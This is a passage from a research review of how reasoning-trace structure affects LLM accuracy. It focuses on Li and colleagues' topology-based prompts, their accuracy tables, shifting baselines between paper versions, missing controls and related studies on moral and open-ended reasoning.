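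Asking the model for its answer immediately gives a closer measure of what it has already worked out. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every step. They found that models typically move from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. A failed branch after this point is very unlikely to have caused a wrong answer, but FSF counts it the same as an earlier one.

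Neither method shows whether the model needed to write a given sentence or had already done the work internally. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) therefore intervenes on the computation behind a step instead of its wording. If the model's confidence in its answer barely changes, the step probably only stated what earlier steps had determined.

Feng and colleagues' editing left open whether the chance of a correct answer falls across a typical failed branch or only across those in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues' data could also help answer this, because they measured the chance of reaching an answer before and after every step, in both right and wrong attempts. Someone would first need to label the failed branches in those traces. Most of the traces come from small models with thinking mode off and may contain few failed branches,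 so the thinking-mode traces would probably be the best place to start.

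## Prompting a model to follow the successful pattern

If a certain structure helps a model reach right answers, telling the model to use it should raise accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this with prompts based on the successful topologies, the seven-element graphs most associated with correct answers. Unlike cutting failed branches from wrong answers, this method doesn't require knowing whether an attempt succeeds, because the model gets the instructions before it starts.

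### From a topology to a prompt

A program writes each topology as a numbered list of elements, then adds lines such as "A → B" to show which elements follow one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns this into a prompt for one type of problem, with a goal for each element and five concrete actions for carrying it out. Every problem of that type gets the same prompt. The shortest prompt, for story problems, is 344 words, and the longest, for dilemmas, is 1,215.

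The dilemma prompt has three phases:

1. Selective attention: pick out the values, constraints, people affected and uncertainties that create the dilemma.
2. Compositionality, together with productivity, sequential organisation and strategy selection: build an account of the dilemma from its parts, generate possible responses, put dependent decisions in order and choose a way to resolve the conflict.
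3. Adaptive detail management, together with logical coherence: examine the decisive details while checking that the whole position is consistent.

The order of the phases comes from the topology, but most of the advice comes from Claude. For example, one action under selective attention is to identify consequences that may be irreversible. This is sensible advice about dilemmas, but the topology contains nothing like it. So the prompt could help even if the order of its phases made no difference.

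Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, had models write their own plans. The model receives about 40 general suggestions, such as "use critical thinking", and a few example problems without answers. It selects the useful suggestions, rewrites them to suit the task, and arranges them into a plan with blanks to fill in. For most tasks, it makes one plan and uses it for every problem. These are the results for GPT-4:

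| Test | Step-by-step prompt | Plan-then-solve prompt | SELF-DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks) | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| Thinking for Doing (choosing actions based on people's mental states) | 52% | 53% | 85% |
| MATH (200 competition problems) | 71% | 70% | 73% |

The gain over step-by-step prompting on MATH is only about four problems. The team found that 87.5% of another model's plans for MATH were correct, and that about three quarters of the failures came from calculation mistakes, which a plan can't do much about.

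Zhou and colleagues also tried each suggestion separately and took a majority vote over the answers. On the two tasks where they compared this with a single plan that combined suggestions, the plan was more accurate and needed about a fortieth as many calls to the model. This is some evidence that combining suggestions helps, but it doesn't show whether their order matters.

### Which models and problems gained

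Li and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 11 types of problem. For each model and type, they chose 50 problems, aiming for half that the model had originally solved and half that it had failed. GPT-4.1 marked the answers the models gave with and without guidance. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the models split into thirds by their original accuracy.

| Problem type | Weakest five | Middle five | Strongest five | All 15 |
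|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | -3.6 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Story | -1.2 | +9.2 | +7.2 | +5.1 |
| Rule-using | -3.2 | +1.6 | +9.2 | +2.5 |
| Decision-making | -10.8 | -3.6 | -0.8 | -5.1 |
| Troubleshooting | -8.0 | -5.2 | +5.2 | -2.7 |
| Diagnosis-solution | -1.6 | -0.8 | +4.4 | +0.7 |
| Case analysis | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Design | -6.4 | -3.6 | +2.0 | -2.7 |
| Dilemma | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 | +10.0 |
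| Logical | -7.2 | -6.0 | -4.0 | -5.7 |
| Factual recall | -6.4 | +4.8 | +6.8 | +1.7 |
| All types | -3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 | +0.9 |

Guidance raised the strongest models from 59.0% to 64.3%. They gained 9.7 points on the three ill-structured types (case analysis, design and dilemmas) and 5.9 on the three well-structured ones (algorithmic, story and rule-using). Across all 15 models, the gains were 4.4 and 2.6 points. The 2.6 is from the paper's table and matches the average of the three rows for well-structured types, but the paper's text gives 1.6.

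The average gain across the 15 models comes entirely from dilemmas, as the changes on the other ten types average out to zero. But the strongest models gain an average of 4.0 points even when dilemmas are left out.

Li and colleagues argue that guidance helps most on ill-structured problems partly because elements better predict success there. But they found the strongest association on the intermediate types (decision-making, troubleshooting and diagnosis-solution), where guidance lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. Even the strongest models gained only 2.9 points on these types, less than they gained on well-structured problems. The strength of the association therefore doesn't seem to explain why the prompts work on dilemmas.

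They also report that guidance helps a model more if the model was more accurate to begin with, with a p-value below 10^-15. A value that small probably comes from counting each answer as a separate observation. With one observation per model, the correlation between original accuracy and gain is about 0.64, and it falls to about 0.4 without the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, which lost the most. Some weak models gained a lot on particular types of problem. DeepHermes-3, for example, lost 36 points on story problems but gained 30 on dilemmas.

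Li and colleagues suggest that weak models can't follow a complicated plan and solve the problem at the same time. That is plausible, but the prompts also require the final answer in a strict data format, and a weak model might lose marks by getting the format wrong. Counting the badly formatted answers would show how much this matters.

### Why the gains shrank between versions

Li and colleagues reported improvements of up to 66.7% in the first version of the paper, from November 2025. They lowered this figure to 26.7% in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The lower figure matches the average gain on case analysis in the paper's second version.

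The first version reported relative changes instead of percentage points, so a model that went from 25 to 40 correct answers out of 50 had improved by 60% rather than 30 points. The headline figure of 66.7% was for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on diagnosis-solution problems. According to the latest accuracy figures, that model originally solved only 6 of these 84 problems, so the 66.7% may represent about four extra problems, from 6 to 10. In the third version, the same model's accuracy on these problems fell by 4 points.

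The baseline for the comparison also seems to have changed. In the first version, 68 of the 110 published changes are exact multiples of 4%, as you would expect if the baseline score was usually 25 out of 50. That would mean the team compared new guided answers with the original unguided ones.

That comparison would be biased, because models don't solve exactly the same problems every time. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of the problems it solved before and 28% of those it failed. If half the problems came from each group, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 59% without any guidance. A weak model's accuracy would tend to fall, because many of its original successes were lucky.

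The third version gives an unguided accuracy of 59.0% for the strongest models. For a few types, these models had failed fewer than 25 problems, so an even split was impossible. Replacing the missing failures with solved problems would raise the starting accuracy only to about 53%. The models therefore probably answered the problems again without guidance, which would make the comparison fair. But the paper doesn't say so, and GPT-4.1 may instead have marked the original answers again, which would leave some of the bias.

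This change could explain much of the drop in the reported gains. In the first version, the five models that are now the strongest third improved by an average of 26%, or about 13 points, across the ten types shown. In the third version, they gained 5.6 points on the same types. The difference is 7 or 8 points, and starting from 59% instead of 53% would account for about 6 of them. This estimate is rough because the prompts or marking may also have changed.

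The results for design problems changed in the opposite direction. In the first version, every model scored zero on them with guidance, and the team left these problems out of the table. In the third version, guidance lowered scores by only 2.7 points on average. Zeros for every model suggest a fault in the prompt or the marking rather than a harmful way of reasoning.

### What the missing controls would test

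Li and colleagues compare each guided prompt with an unguided one. They don't report results for a prompt of equal length, one based on the typical topology, or one with the same elements in a different order. The gain could come from the longer instructions, the information about the type of problem, or Claude's advice, rather than from the successful topology.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) includes a control that would help here, in which the model receives instructions that are similar in length and format but irrelevant to the task. This separates the effect of useful guidance from that of a long, official-looking prompt.

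*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) also tests scrambled reasoning. When models wrote database queries from requests in a novice's wording, filler text of the same length made no detectable difference. Scrambled reasoning did better than the filler, and three models gained 6.6 to 7.9 points from it. Those gains were not statistically significant after correction for all 72 comparisons, so they may be due to chance. Still, if scrambled reasoning can raise accuracy, a topology prompt should have to outperform a scrambled version of itself before its gains are attributed to its order.

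A prompt based on the typical topology would be a harder test on some types than on others. For the case analyses among the thirty problems that people also solved, the successful and typical model topologies share six of their seven elements. Prompts based on them would contain much the same advice, so any difference in accuracy would come mainly from the order and grouping of the elements.

The topologies also come from the same collection of problems that Li and colleagues used for testing. A list of seven elements can't reveal any answers, but it may fit these problems and models better than new ones. This matters most for small categories such as diagnosis-solution, where the 50 test problems for each model come from the 84 used to build the topology. Building the topologies from one set of problems and testing on another would avoid this.

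The judging of dilemmas is another concern, because GPT-4.1 compares each response with one by Claude, which also wrote the guidance. A model told to cover the affected parties, constraints and irreversible consequences may write an answer that is more like Claude's, or just looks more thorough, without reaching a better decision. The large gain on dilemmas and tiny gain on algorithmic problems fit this explanation, but the loss on design problems doesn't, since a judge biased towards thorough answers should favour guided designs too. People could check this by comparing guided and unguided answers without knowing which is which, preferably after the answers are edited to a similar length.

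### Whether models reason as instructed

Guidance might also improve the final answer without changing the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) finds that many reasoning models appear to follow instructions in their answers but often fail to do so in their traces. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 ignores a word limit on its reasoning and still answers correctly.

*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports a simpler test, in which models had to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." Qwen3-8B did so slightly more than half the time on GPQA questions, but Qwen3-14B put the sentence at the start of its answer instead. Qwen3-14B also had the largest gain in Li and colleagues' table, 34 points on dilemmas. Perhaps it used the three phases to outline its answer and reasoned much as before. Or it may have followed them in its reasoning, since a relevant plan may be easier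 to follow than an instruction to write an irrelevant sentence.

*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted models to use particular strategies on logic puzzles, and the researchers read a few outputs for each type of prompt to check whether the models complied. Li and colleagues could check many more traces because they already have a method for coding the elements in them, but they don't report using it on the guided traces. If accuracy rose only when the trace followed the successful topology more closely, that would support their explanation, although models might also follow instructions better on easier problems.

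### Other evidence on order and open-ended tasks

The clearest tests of whether a trace's order matters use problems with known answers. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished traces and had models extract the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't change. But a finished trace already contains the intermediate results, so a model can find them in any order. Writing a trace is different, because the model can't use a result it hasn't produced yet.

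*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found, on a single puzzle, that a structured prompt stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first. This makes sense, since reasoning written after the conclusion can't change it. The result is little help in deciding whether selective attention should come before compositionality when both come before the answer.

Structured prompts seem to help on moral problems in some comparisons but not others. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models on four datasets and found that prompts based on value systems and ethical theories improved performance, though these prompts supply moral ideas as well as a structure. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) found that prompts with several stages often did worse than compact ones at classifying moral judgments. That seems at odds with the large gain from Li and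 colleagues' 1,215-word dilemma prompt. The difference may be because a classification has a fixed label, so a model can't earn marks by discussing more considerations.

Other studies measure something other than answer quality. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated answers by their stage on Kohlberg's scale of moral development and found no significant difference between three kinds of prompt. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) had models identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and then reach a judgment, always in that order. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the placement and order of instructions, using 1,200 cases and four models, to see whether the verdicts changed. None of these studies reorders the steps of reasoning on open-ended problems and compares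 the quality of the answers.

Researchers have also tried to train better structure into models. *R2-Write* (2026) finds that reasoning models plan a lot when writing but rarely verify or backtrack, much as Li and colleagues found little verification on case analyses. The researchers argue that some faults in writing, such as not doing what the user asked, can be checked even though taste can't. They rewarded useful reflection and revision during training, which improved the writing and reduced redundant reflection. Because the reward was for the quality of reflection and revision, the result doesn't show that a particular sequence of steps is best.

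Training can also improve open-ended answers without prescribing a structure. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models reason at length before answering, and a separate model scores the responses. This brought substantial gains on a wide range of tasks. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts with good answers and reconstructs reasoning that could plausibly have led to them, for models to learn from. Comparing both methods with the rewards from *R2-Write* on the same model would show whether specifying the kind of reasoning improves on rewarding or imitating good answers alone.
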